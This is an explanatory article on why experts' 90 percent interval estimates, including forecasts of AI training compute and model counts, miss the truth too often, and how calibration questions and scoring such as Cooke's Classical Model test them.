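# Why experts' interval estimates of AI quantities are too narrow, and how to elicit better ones

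## What a 90 percent interval claims and how it is checked

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject what they believe about a number that nobody can look up. Companies and governments use it when they have little data, for example on the failure rate of a new machine or the demand for a product not yet on sale. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes the result as a subjective probability distribution, which specifies how likely the expert thinks each possible value is. Usually, though, the expert gives only a low value and a high value and says she is 90 percent sure the truth lies between them.

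AI forecasts often take this form. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many AI models will have been trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by the end of 2028. Their median is 81, with a 90 percent interval from 45 to 148. The interval came from a simulation that relied partly on judgement. Where two estimates of the growth in computing disagreed, Kumar and Manning gave one three times the weight of the other, a choice they call subjective.

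McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90 percent intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. To judge how bad that is, and whether it applies to a particular expert, we need to know exactly what a 90 percent interval claims.

### Fractiles and intervals

An uncertain quantity is a number with one true value, now or at a stated date, that the person judging it does not know. One example is the compute of the largest AI training run by the end of 2028, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model (usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operations). In a made-up case, an expert gives 10^28 to 10^29 operations as her 90 percent interval and puts the middle near 3.2 x 10^28.

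Her three numbers are fractiles. A fractile is the value below which a stated share of a judge's probability lies. Her 0.05 fractile, or 5th percentile, is 10^28, her 0.5 fractile, or median, is 3.2 x 10^28, and her 0.95 fractile is 10^29. She therefore gives a 1 in 20 chance that the largest run stays below 10^28, a 1 in 20 chance that it exceeds 10^29, and even odds that it falls above or below the median. A 90 percent interval conventionally leaves 5 percent at each end, although a range with 2 percent below it and 8 percent above it would also hold 90 percent.

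An analyst can elicit the same belief with two kinds of question. In a fixed-probability question, the analyst gives a probability and asks for the value, as in "What figure are you 95 percent sure the largest run will stay below?" In a fixed-value question, the analyst gives a value or range and asks for the probability, as in "How likely is it that the largest run will exceed 10^29?" If an expert's beliefs are consistent and she answers 10^29 to the first question, she will answer 5 percent to the second.

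McKenzie and colleagues use the term "subjective confidence intervals" and list "credible intervals", "uncertainty intervals" and "fractile assessments" among the other names for much the same thing. "Subjective" distinguishes these intervals from the confidence intervals a statistician computes from a sample. The statistician's 90 percent describes how often the method would succeed over many samples, whereas the expert's describes her degree of belief about one number.

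### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10^28 to 10^29 is as long as the step from 1 to 10. The base-ten logarithm of a power of ten is its exponent, so 10^28 becomes 28 and 10^29 becomes 29. The midpoint is 28.5, which gives the expert's median of 10^28.5, or about 3.2 x 10^28. On a linear scale, the midpoint would be 5.5 x 10^28, about 1.7 times higher.

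The width ratio of an interval is its high end divided by its low end. Here it is 10. For Kumar and Manning's count of models it is 148 divided by 45, or about 3.3, which is roughly half an order of magnitude. Their interval is nearly symmetric in ratios, since the median of 81 is about 1.8 times the low end and the high end is about 1.8 times the median. It is lopsided in absolute terms, with the median 36 above the low end and 67 below the high end.

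Ratios suit quantities that grow by multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics from a research institute that tracks AI, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models (the largest and most capable ones) at 5 times a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, for a total increase of roughly 10,000 times, and a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The fictitious expert's interval therefore amounts to being unsure by eight or nine months in either direction about when the trend will reach a given size, even though the interval looks enormous when written out in zeros.

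### Ceilings, and quantities that start near zero

The definition of training compute sets no maximum, but practical limits exist, chiefly electric power and the supply of chips. These limits change with spending and time, and forecasters have to guess at what level they will constrain training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios, in which the hardware for the largest training run in 2030 costs $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. The top figure was about $2 trillion until the forecasters worked out how much power it implied and halved it. The first model above 10^28 operations appears in 2027 in the high scenario, 2028 in the middle one and 2029 in the low one. The low scenario would put the true value below the fictitious expert's range.

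Revenue and task length also have no fixed upper limit. The size of the economy limits what AI companies can earn in any one year, but the economy can grow. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks an AI system can complete, and it can range from minutes to years or longer.

AI's share of gross domestic product is different, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. McKenzie and colleagues would class it as a bounded question, their term for one that asks for a percentage; an unbounded question asks for a quantity. At present the ceiling does little to narrow the range of plausible answers, because the share starts so low. Epoch AI describes capital spending on AI as approaching $1 trillion a year. The institute's 2025 scenarios equate $13 trillion with a little over 10 percent of world GDP, so $1 trillion is near 1 percent, two orders of magnitude below the ceiling.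 (Spending on equipment is only a rough stand-in for AI's share of output, which depends heavily on what one counts.) An expert who thought the share might be anywhere from 0.5 to 20 percent in some future year would give an interval with a width ratio of 40, four times that of the compute example.

### How wide is wide enough?

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, distinguish two reasons a judge needs to give a range. One of their questions is about the daily commute of a full-time worker picked at random in Philadelphia. Commutes vary, so even someone who has the census figures must give a range. This real variation is called aleatory uncertainty. Someone without the figures also doesn't know the middle or spread of the distribution. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it calls for a wider range. A judge whose range matched the spread of real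 commutes exactly but was centred on a wrong guess would miss too often.

The compute example shows how much the second kind can add. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for the historical growth rate, and in mid-2026 it listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 x 10^26 operations. Two and a half years of growth from there gives 1.6 x 10^28 operations at the slow rate and 4.4 x 10^28 at the fast one, a width ratio of under 3. An expert who stopped there would be assuming that the trend will hold, that the estimate for Grok 4 is right, and that nobody has run anything larger without announcing it. The calculation also counts growth from mid-2026. If it is counted from a year earlier, when xAI released Grok 4, growth of 5 times a year gives 1.4 x 10^29, which is above the top of the fictitious expert's interval, so a width ratio of 10 doesn't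 seem excessive.

### Hits, misses and the word "overconfidence"

An interval that contains the true value is a hit, and the hit rate is the share of hits in a set of intervals. A judge is calibrated if 90 percent of their 90 percent intervals are hits over the long run. McKenzie and colleagues asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, 40 questions and told both groups to expect about four misses. They counted a true value exactly on a boundary as a hit, as is normal. Nobody can check the expert's 2028 forecast before 2028, so an analyst decides how far to trust it by asking the expert calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will know and the expert does not.

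A low hit rate is a sign of overprecision, which means being too sure of one's accuracy. The everyday word "overconfidence" covers more than that, and Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), split it into three, using a ten-question quiz:

- Overestimation: a student believes that he got five answers right and got three.
- Overplacement: a student guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class did better.
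- Overprecision: 100 students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above it.

These errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy show that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance yet wrongly believe that they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is more persistent. The distinction also affects which experiments count as evidence. In many studies, researchers ask a question with two possible answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and then ask how sure the person is. Being too sure of an answer in that format is both overestimation and overprecision, so researchers cannot measure the two separately. About 64 percent of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found dealt with overestimation and only 31 percent with overprecision, so a claim that "experts are overconfident"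 may rest on work that has little to do with intervals.

A low hit rate can also hide directional error, the tendency for estimates to fall on one side of the truth. If a calibrated judge gives 90 percent ranges for 40 questions, about two should be too high and two too low. Participants in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024) gave 90 percent ranges that contained only about 30 to 35 percent of the true values, and most of the ranges that missed were too high. The scale was open at the top and closed at the bottom, which left more room to err upwards. Widening such ranges by a set factor, known as stretching, would capture more of the true values but leave the estimates off-centre. An analyst should therefore count high and low misses separately.

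For the same reason, McKenzie and colleagues measure an interval's width separately from its error, which is the distance between its midpoint and the truth. They warn that the midpoint can be a poor stand-in for a person's best guess when the estimate is near a natural boundary such as zero. In the compute example, the linear midpoint is a poor stand-in because it is 1.7 times the expert's median.

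Even with a high hit rate, intervals can be too wide to be useful. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates for a house that sells for $500,000, one of $480,000 to $520,000 and the other of $200,000 to $800,000. Both are hits, but only the narrower one would help a buyer decide what to bid. A judge could reach a perfect hit rate by always answering "between zero and a googol," so analysts also use scoring rules, which are formulas that penalize width as well as misses.

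### How many questions a verdict needs

Suppose that at the end of 2028 the largest run turns out to be 2 x 10^29, which is outside the expert's interval. A calibrated expert would also miss 1 time in 10, so one miss does not prove that her intervals are too narrow, but it is some evidence that they are. An expert whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth only half the time misses five times as often as a calibrated one, so the miss multiplies the odds that she is that overconfident, rather than calibrated, by five. If the alternative to calibration is that her intervals contain the truth 80 percent of the time, the miss only doubles the odds.

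A short quiz is also a weak test of calibration. A calibrated judge who gives 90 percent intervals for four independent questions has a 66 percent chance (0.9^4) of getting all four right, and so misses at least one about a third of the time. For ten questions, the chance of exactly k hits is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten, times 0.9^k, times 0.1^(10−k). This gives 34.9 percent for ten hits, 38.7 percent for nine and 19.4 percent for eight. The remaining 7 percent is the chance of seven or fewer hits, so about seven in a hundred calibrated experts would look overprecise on a ten-question test.

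Longer tests detect overprecision more reliably, as the same formula shows. Each row below gives a pass mark that few calibrated judges fall below and the chance that an overprecise judge falls below it.

| Questions | Score that counts as failing | Calibrated judge fails | Judge with a true hit rate of 80 percent fails | Judge with a true hit rate of 50 percent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 or fewer | 7% | 32% | 95% |
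| 20 | 15 or fewer | 4% | 37% | 99% |
| 40 | 32 or fewer | 4% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer | 4% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Ten questions are usually enough to detect overprecision as severe as that of the typical participant in these experiments. Distinguishing an 80 percent hit rate from a 90 percent one takes roughly a hundred questions, and few busy experts will answer that many.

This check assumes that the outcomes are independent, which they often aren't. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) reports an experiment in which 103 people in Pittsburgh gave 90 percent intervals for the city's high temperature one month ahead. Their hit rate was 74 percent. In the next experiment, a different group did the same for Washington, DC, and the hit rate was 29 percent. The participants and the season had changed, so the difference could have several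 explanations. But within each experiment, nearly everyone was forecasting a similar temperature. The actual highs fell between 67 and 73 degrees Fahrenheit in Pittsburgh and between 31 and 40 in Washington. Weather that surprises one person in such a group tends to surprise most of them, so 103 intervals provide far less information than they would if each were for a separate, independent outcome.

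This problem affects AI forecasts more than temperature forecasts. If fifty experts give intervals for the size of the largest training run of 2028, all fifty will be checked against the same outcome. If one expert forecasts that run's compute, cost, power draw and developer's revenue, a single slump in investment could make all four outcomes fall below her intervals. Her hit rate on those four would be weak evidence of her calibration, so an analyst does better to choose calibration questions whose outcomes don't share a cause, or that come from different years.

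## How often stated intervals catch the true value, and why they fall short

Much of the later work on interval estimates starts from a study that Alpert and Raiffa reported in 1969. They asked students for fractiles of several uncertain quantities, which gave 50 and 98 percent intervals for each. The 98 percent intervals missed 42 percent of the true values instead of the expected 2 percent, as Yaniv and Foster recount in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997). The 50 percent intervals were also too narrow and contained only a third of the true values. If the errors had followed a bell curve, the students would have needed to make their 50 percent intervals about 1.6 times as wide and their 98 percent intervals about 2.9 times as wide. They did worst at the extremes, where they had to judge which values would be very surprising.

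Alpert and Raiffa wanted to train people to give better intervals, but warnings and feedback helped less than one might expect. Yaniv and Foster cite the study as evidence that people fail to widen their intervals even after a warning, and McKenzie and colleagues list it among attempts at correction that were "only modestly successful". Alpert and Raiffa saw a problem with simply telling people to widen their intervals. The amount of widening needed varied a great deal across questions and students, so someone who learns that her intervals are too narrow still doesn't know how much to widen the next one.

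Later experimenters mostly asked for 90 percent intervals and found hit rates between 30 and 60 percent.

### What expertise changes

Most of those experiments used undergraduates, who answered questions such as how long an Asian elephant's pregnancy lasts, so the results might not apply to experts making estimates in their own field. McKenzie and colleagues review the few studies of professionals, and most of the results are no better. Russo and Schoemaker questioned people in advertising, petroleum, money management and other fields about their own industries, and the 90 and 95 percent intervals they collected typically had hit rates of 40 to 60 percent. Önkal and colleagues compared professional currency forecasters with well-informed amateurs. The professionals made better point forecasts, but the two groups' 90 percent intervals were equally wide and had similar hit rates, between 40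 and 56 percent.

Auditors did much better. When Tomassini and colleagues asked them about account balances, their 98 percent intervals contained the true value 93 percent of the time, and their 50 and 80 percent intervals tended to be too wide. Their profession may not explain this result, because the experimenters had trained them in detail, asked them for several fractiles and let them revise their answers. The study also had no untrained or non-expert group for comparison.

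McKenzie and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of knowledge from other differences between professionals and students. Half of their 40 questions were about the University of California, San Diego, where the students were the experts, and half were about the information technology industry, where the IT professionals were. If one group is older or more cautious, that should affect its answers on both halves, whereas an effect of knowledge should reverse direction between the halves.

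Half of the questions on each subject asked for percentages, such as the share of freshmen who lived off campus. On these questions, the midpoints of experts' intervals were closer to the truth than those of novices, but experts' intervals were also narrower, which nearly offset the gain in hit rate. Experts' intervals contained the true value 44 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for novices, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

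On the other half of the questions, experts were less overconfident than novices, although people often cite this study for the claim that the two groups are equally overconfident. These questions asked for quantities without a fixed ceiling, such as IBM's revenue. Experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their intervals were no narrower than novices'. Experts' intervals contained the true value 43 percent of the time, against 36 percent for novices, which was still 47 points short of the 90 percent experts claimed. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the experts' advantage here is an exception. The true answers to the IT questions averaged over 27 billion, against about 12,000 for the university questions, and they think the students had trouble making their intervals wide enough for such large numbers. But most AI forecasts also concern quantities without a fixed ceiling,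 so this is probably the more relevant finding for them.

### Cooke's expert panels

The largest body of evidence on working experts comes from Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology. In his procedure, the Classical Model, experts answer calibration questions from their own field alongside the questions the client cares about. They give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. By the time of Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), the collection included 107 expert panels, with an average of 11 experts and 14 calibration questions per panel. Their subjects include volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets, the spread of Asian carp in Lake Erie and food prices after Brexit.

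Cooke gives no pooled hit rate for these panels. He scores each expert on statistical accuracy, which also takes the median into account. An expert's three fractiles divide the possible values into four ranges, and if she is calibrated, the true values will fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out the calculation. With N questions, and with s standing for the observed share in each range and p for the expected share, the statistic is

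2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s/p).

The analyst compares the result to a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would deviate at least this much by chance. Analysts usually reject the claim that the expert being tested is calibrated if this probability is below 5 percent.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions and gets six hits, three on each side of her median, with two true values below her intervals and two above. The statistic is 6.2 and the probability about 10 percent, so she passes. With five hits she fails however evenly the true values are spread, because the statistic is at least 10.6 and the probability at most 1.4 percent. She can also fail with nine hits. If all ten true values are below her medians and one of them is also below her interval, the probability is 0.3 percent. The score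 therefore penalizes estimates that are consistently too high or too low, as well as intervals that are too narrow.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, applied this test to 516 experts from 49 panels held since 2006. Only 133 (26 percent) passed, whereas roughly 95 percent of calibrated experts would. In a later count, 140 of 530 passed, also 26 percent.

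That pass rate of 26 percent fits a typical hit rate of around half. If every expert answered ten questions, and true values were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, about 25 percent of experts would pass with a long-run hit rate of 50 percent. About 46 percent would pass with a hit rate of 60 percent, and about 97 percent with a hit rate of 90 percent. The typical hit rate could be somewhat higher than half, because the experts answered nearly 13 questions on average and longer tests are harder to pass, and because some will have failed through directional error. Hit rates also vary between experts. In one Australian Department of Defence reliability assessment, which used Cooke's method and a second protocol, the average expert's 90 percent intervals had a hit rate of 36 percent.

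The test assumes that the outcomes are independent, and the previous section's temperature forecasts showed how misleading that assumption can be. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model (2026)* finds that when one cause drives several of the answers, the test fails calibrated experts more often than its 5 percent threshold implies. Some of the 383 experts who failed may have done so for this reason, although shared causes would have to be very strong to account for most of the failures.

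Experts on the same panel perform very differently. The best and worst scores generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, and most panels have one or two experts who pass. To check whether luck could explain this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. The real panel's average score beat 95 percent of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the real experts also differed only by chance.

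*A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) had already analysed roughly 5,000 intervals from Cooke's collection, each stated at 90 percent confidence. It found significant differences in overconfidence between studies, between experts and between questions. However, some questions had several recorded outcomes, and these suggested that much of the apparent difference between questions was noise, so a wrong answer may be weak evidence that a question was hard.

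Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, seem to disagree, since they find that questions account for more of the variation in performance than experts do. Cooke's 2025 analysis of 40 larger panels helps reconcile the two. He recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution and found that the question explained 40 percent of the variation and the expert 8 percent. When he looked only at whether the value fell inside the 90 percent interval, the expert mattered more than the question. Colleagues who read the same literature tend to put their medians too high or too low together, but they vary more individually in whether they leave enough room for error. An analyst who wants to know whether a particular expert's intervals are too narrow therefore needs that expert's own record. (The sizes of the errors in this collection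 also vary enormously, with some forecasts wrong by several orders of magnitude.)

### Wide ranges are unhelpful

Yaniv and Foster argue that people keep their intervals narrow because they want to be useful. A forecaster who expects inflation of "2 to 20 percent" will very likely be right, but her forecast is too wide to be of much use. In an earlier study, they showed people two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, and told them that the true number was 159. Ninety percent preferred the narrow estimate, although only the wide one contained the true number.

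Timing adds to the pressure to give narrow intervals. Listeners can see immediately whether an estimate is informative, but the true value may not be known for years. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, forecasters therefore get plenty of feedback on being vague and very little on being overprecise.

If this account is right, the width of an interval should depend more on what people find natural to say than on the confidence level requested. Yaniv and Foster tested this with 42 general-knowledge questions in three studies, each with a different group of just over 40 people. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, by marking a range on a choice of coarse and fine scales. Another gave 95 percent intervals, and the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error. A typical interval was 11.4 units wide in the conversational group, 13.2 in the 95 percent group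 and 12.9 in the plus-or-minus group, and the differences were not statistically significant. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value 43 percent of the time.

The intervals were still informative. People who gave wider ones made larger errors, and those in the conversational group who chose the finest scale were right about as often as those who chose much coarser ones. People evidently sensed which answers they knew well. Yaniv and Foster conclude that a listener is better off treating an interval as a guide to the likely size of the error than as a range that almost certainly contains the truth.

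That guide can fail badly, however. Yaniv and Foster calculated how far each person in the 95 percent group would have to widen every interval to reach a 95 percent hit rate. The median factor was 17, and nobody needed less than 5. With bell-curve errors and a hit rate of 43 percent, a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough. The actual factors were larger because a minority of the misses were enormous. In about 1 case in 18, the true value lay more than ten interval widths from the middle of the interval. If someone puts the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million, a factor of 5 widens the interval to 80 to 380 million, and a factor of 17 puts the low end below zero. A wish to be helpful could explain why a person who privately thinks "150 to 320" says "200 to 260". It less easily explains a miss by ten widths, which looks more like not knowing how wrong one could be.

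### Small samples, first guesses and overlooked errors

Other psychologists, Juslin, Winman and Hansson, propose that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as the full range of possibilities. Suppose an expert estimating the cost of a new data centre thinks of four comparable ones and gives the lowest and highest of their costs as her interval. If the new centre comes from the same population as the four, its cost is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it has a 2 in 5 chance of being the lowest or the highest. Her interval therefore has a 60 percent chance of containing the true cost, even though she made no mistake about any of the four.

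The range of n remembered cases contains a new case with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). Three cases give 50 percent, close to the hit rate experimenters usually find. A 90 percent hit rate takes 19 cases, and few people can hold 19 data centres in mind at once.

The same small sample does much less harm if an analyst asks for a probability instead. If one of the expert's four data centres cost more than $10 billion, she might say there is a 25 percent chance that the new one will too. That answer is imprecise, but the share in a small sample is right on average, whereas its range is nearly always narrower than the population's. The theory therefore predicts that people will look much more overprecise on fixed-probability questions than on fixed-value ones.

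It may also explain why knowledge helps so little. The interval is limited by how many cases a person can think about at one time, and an expert may be no better at this than a novice. Her cases will be more relevant, so her interval will be better placed and often narrower, but it will catch the true value about as often as a novice's. McKenzie and colleagues found this pattern for percentages. The explanation fits the results for quantities less well, because experts' intervals there were no narrower.

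Yaniv and Foster's results give little support to a much older explanation, usually called anchoring, that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. If that were the cause, making people state the guess first should produce narrower intervals. But people who wrote down a best guess and then a margin of error gave intervals about as wide as those who went straight to a low and a high value, and their intervals caught the true value 45 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the other group. The comparison isn't clean, because the people who gave a margin of error had no confidence level to meet, and those in the other group may have had a guess in mind without writing it down.

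Moore argues in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2023) that people neglect the many ways they could be wrong. An expert making the previous section's compute forecast, for example, might allow for slower or faster growth but forget about unannounced models. If so, overprecision should be worst where there are many ways to go wrong, and mild when someone chooses between two answers. Soll and Klayman did find much less overconfidence in two-choice questions than in intervals, some of which were only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be.

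Moore's account resembles that of Juslin, Winman and Hansson, since in both the error comes from what fails to come to mind, but they suggest different remedies. Prompting an expert to list reasons she might be wrong should help if she is overlooking them, but asking her about probabilities should help more if she is computing a range from too few cases. These accounts are compatible, since a person could easily remember four cases, forget the unannounced ones and then narrow the range to sound useful.

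### Are these people's real 90 percent intervals?

Low hit rates may not show that people are too sure of themselves, because a person who gives a 90 percent interval in these experiments may not believe it is 90 percent likely to contain the true value. People rarely use 90 percent intervals in ordinary life. Someone who says she will arrive "between 5:00 and 5:30" is making a reasonable guess, perhaps with even odds of being right, and she may answer the experimenter the same way. Her probabilities might then be sound, and the error would be in treating her interval as a 90 percent interval.

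People's own assessments of their intervals support this. Experimenters asked each person for ten 90 percent intervals, then asked how many contained the true value. The average answer was about six, although anyone who took the instructions literally should have said nine. McKenzie and colleagues report that people's estimates of their own hits consistently fall between the stated confidence and the actual hit rate.

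Intervals also respond weakly to the confidence level. Experimenters found no statistically significant difference in width between 75 percent and 99 percent intervals, although for anyone whose beliefs follow a bell curve, the 99 percent interval should be more than twice as wide. If a forecaster's two intervals were nearly the same and she believed both, she would have to think there was a 24 percent chance that the truth lay just outside the narrower one but inside the wider one, which is hard to believe of anyone estimating a city's population.

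Cesarini and colleagues tested how much of the measured overconfidence came from how the question was asked. They had people estimate how many of their own and other people's intervals contained the true value, let them repeat the task, and paid them. Asking for these counts and paying people together reduced measured overconfidence by about 65 percent. They conclude that much of the overconfidence is an artefact of the response format, and attribute people's dislike of wide intervals to the same trade-off between accuracy and usefulness that Yaniv and Foster describe.

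The 65 percent reduction is in measured overconfidence, which can fall without any interval getting wider. Suppose 40 percent of a person's 90 percent intervals contain the true value. Measured against the 90 percent she was asked for, her overconfidence is 50 points. If she then estimates that 60 percent of her intervals are right, and the analyst uses that figure instead, her overconfidence falls to 20 points, a 60 percent reduction. With these invented but fairly typical numbers, 30 of the 50 points come from the difference between the 90 percent she was asked for and the 60 percent she expects. The other 20 are overprecision in the strict sense, because she still expects more hits than she gets. The objection therefore explains a good part of the shortfall, but not all of it.

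*Wide of the Mark* also challenges the usual interpretation. It reports that people overestimated the spread of chance events drawn from known probability distributions, where there is no fact to misremember and an exact right answer exists. If low hit rates came from a general tendency to imagine too little variation, people should have underestimated the spread here too. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin will be between 42 and 58 about 90 percent of the time, so a person who gave "30 to 70" as her 90 percent interval would be overestimating the spread.

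This finding is a serious problem for any theory in which people always draw their distributions too narrowly. It is less reassuring about forecasts, because a known chance process involves only aleatory uncertainty, while someone forecasting the size of a training run doesn't know the process and faces mostly epistemic uncertainty. Moore's explanation is consistent with both findings, since people can list every outcome of a coin toss but not every way an industry might develop. The account based on remembered cases is also consistent with both, because nobody needs to recall earlier cases to think about a coin.

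Whichever explanation is correct, the intervals will mislead people who rely on them. Informal estimates do little harm between people who share the convention and discount accordingly, but McKenzie and colleagues found that listeners discount experts' intervals too little. They showed 136 students the percentage questions from their experiment and asked how many of each group's intervals had contained the true value. The students expected a hit rate of 48 percent for novices, close to the actual 41 percent, but 75 percent for experts, whose actual rate was 44 percent.

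Russo and Schoemaker describe a leading American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales when it was planning a new factory. The company used the range to decide how much capacity to build, but the range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet the demand. The marketing staff may have overlooked something, or they may have known that sales could go higher and thought a wider range would look unhelpful. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to get a better range out of them next time.

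## Whether intervals do worse on quantities that span orders of magnitude

Training compute or AI revenue a few years from now might reach ten times what experts expect, which was never likely for the manufacturer's sales relative to its staff's expectations. People whose intervals are too narrow for ordinary quantities could easily do even worse on quantities like these, and simple arithmetic shows how. Whether they actually do is harder to establish, because the relevant studies vary several things at once.

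The span of a quantity is the width ratio of its proper range, the 90 percent interval that a calibrated judge with the same information would give. Span therefore depends on what the judge knows. The speed of light has a span of almost exactly 1 for a physicist, but someone who only remembers that light is very fast might need a range of several orders of magnitude.

### Why a wide span could lower the hit rate

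Suppose a judge always gives a range from half her best guess to double it. If the proper range is a factor of 2.5 each way (40 to 250 around a guess of 100), her hit rate is about 79 percent, which is good by the standards of the previous section. It falls to about 38 percent if the proper range is a factor of 10 each way.

These figures assume a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a log scale. On a bell curve, 90 percent of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the median. If a factor of 10 equals 1.645 standard deviations, a factor of 2 equals 1.645 × ln 2 / ln 10, or about 0.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, 38 percent of the probability lies within that distance of the median.

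The table compares her with a second judge, whose intervals are always 40 percent as long as they should be on a log scale.

| Proper range, each way from the median | Hit rate of a judge who always allows a factor of 2 | Hit rate of a judge whose intervals are always 40 percent of the proper length |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | over 99% | 49% |
| Factor of 2.5 | 79% | 49% |
| Factor of 5 | 52% | 49% |
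| Factor of 10 | 38% | 49% |
| Factor of 100 | 20% | 49% |

The second judge is badly overprecise, but span doesn't affect her hit rate, because her intervals are always too narrow by the same proportion. A wide span lowers the hit rate only if people fail to widen their intervals in proportion to it. Yaniv and Foster's account gives one reason they might fail to do so, which is that an expert who answers "between 10^27 and 10^30 operations" may feel she has told her listener nothing. The first judge would also look too cautious about quantities she knows well. The auditors in the previous section fit that pattern, since some of their intervals were too wide, although their training could also explain this.

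A judge who thinks of her error as a plus or minus can also get the low end right but set the high end too low. Suppose a quantity has a median of 10 and a proper range of 2 to 50, a factor of 5 each way. She decides the number could be as low as 2 and writes "10 plus or minus 8", an interval from 2 to 18. The true value has a 5 percent chance of being below 2 and a 27 percent chance of being above 18, so her hit rate is about 68 percent, and more than four-fifths of her misses lie above the interval.

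An expert whose estimate is 10 gains little from adding and subtracting a bigger margin. At plus or minus 10, her interval runs from 0 to 20 and still contains the true value only 76 percent of the time. To include 50, it would have to extend down to minus 30, which is impossible for compute or revenue. The same method does almost no harm when the span is narrow. If the proper range is 8 to 12.5, "10 plus or minus 2" contains the true value 86 percent of the time.

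Uncertainty about a growth rate compounds, so a forecaster's range should widen the further ahead she looks. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that training compute will grow by a steady factor of between 3 and 8 a year, a range centred near the historical rate of 5. After one year, the high end of her range is 2.7 times the low end. After three years, the range runs from 27 (3^3) to 512 (8^3) times today's level, so the high end is 19 times the low end. After five years, it is 135 times the low end. If she forgets to compound her uncertainty and still uses a ratio of 2.7 at three years, her hit rate is 42 percent.

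This calculation holds only if the unknown factor persists from year to year. If each year's growth were drawn independently from the same range, fast years would partly cancel slow ones. On a log scale, the range would then widen with the square root of the number of years, and the width ratio after three years would be only 5.5. A forecaster who assumes the years are independent when the cause actually persists, such as investors' willingness to pay for ever larger data centres, would have a hit rate of 66 percent.

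The direction of the misses can help an analyst tell these errors apart. A judge who uses a habitual factor, or who centers a three-year forecast correctly but makes the range too narrow, misses about equally often on both sides. Plus-or-minus thinking produces misses mostly above the interval, and widening both ends by the same amount would do little to fix them.

However, one of the main explanations of overprecision predicts that span will not matter. Juslin, Winman and Hansson propose that people give the range of the few cases they remember. Whether that range contains a new case depends only on how the new case ranks among the remembered ones, and stretching out the values doesn't change the ranking. On their account, an expert who remembers four data centres would have a hit rate of 60 percent whether the centres' costs differed by a factor of 2 or a factor of 1,000.

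### Enormous errors in Cooke's panels

Experts are sometimes wrong by so much that the average error stops being useful. Cooke used the 40 panels in his collection that had at least ten experts and ten calibration questions, for a total of 10,189 forecasts from 698 experts. For each forecast he calculated the absolute percentage error, |f − r| / r, where f is the expert's median and r is the true value. Unlike most averages, the average of these errors did not settle as forecasts accumulated, because errors large enough to shift it kept appearing. Distributions like this are called fat-tailed, and damages from natural disasters are a familiar example.

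Cooke found the same thing when he averaged the experts' medians into one crowd forecast for each of 586 questions. For one quantity with a very small true value, the crowd forecast was off by eight orders of magnitude. The average error of the crowd forecasts was about 23,000 times the true value. A single forecast ten or twenty million times too high would produce that average by itself, so the "eight" is presumably rounded up. One expert could cause an error that large. If nine experts answer 1 and a tenth answers a billion, their average is a hundred million. When Cooke instead used the most statistically accurate expert in each panel, the average error fell to 6.3 times the true value.

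Percentage errors also exaggerate one kind of mistake. A forecast that is 1,000 times too low has an error of 99.9 percent, while one that is 1,000 times too high has an error of 99,900 percent. Quantities close to zero make this worse. Cooke therefore repeated the calculation without the true values below 0.1, and the average of the remaining 535 still kept growing. (That cut-off depends on the unit, since 0.1 kilometres is also 100 metres.)

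Experts make errors of several orders of magnitude, even in their own fields, but the size of these errors doesn't show how often their intervals miss. An expert whose median is 1,000 times too high still scores a hit if her 5th percentile is below the true value, while a median only 10 percent too high leads to a miss if the interval extends just 5 percent below it. To show that a wider span lowers the hit rate, an analyst would need to compare hit rates on questions with wide and narrow spans.

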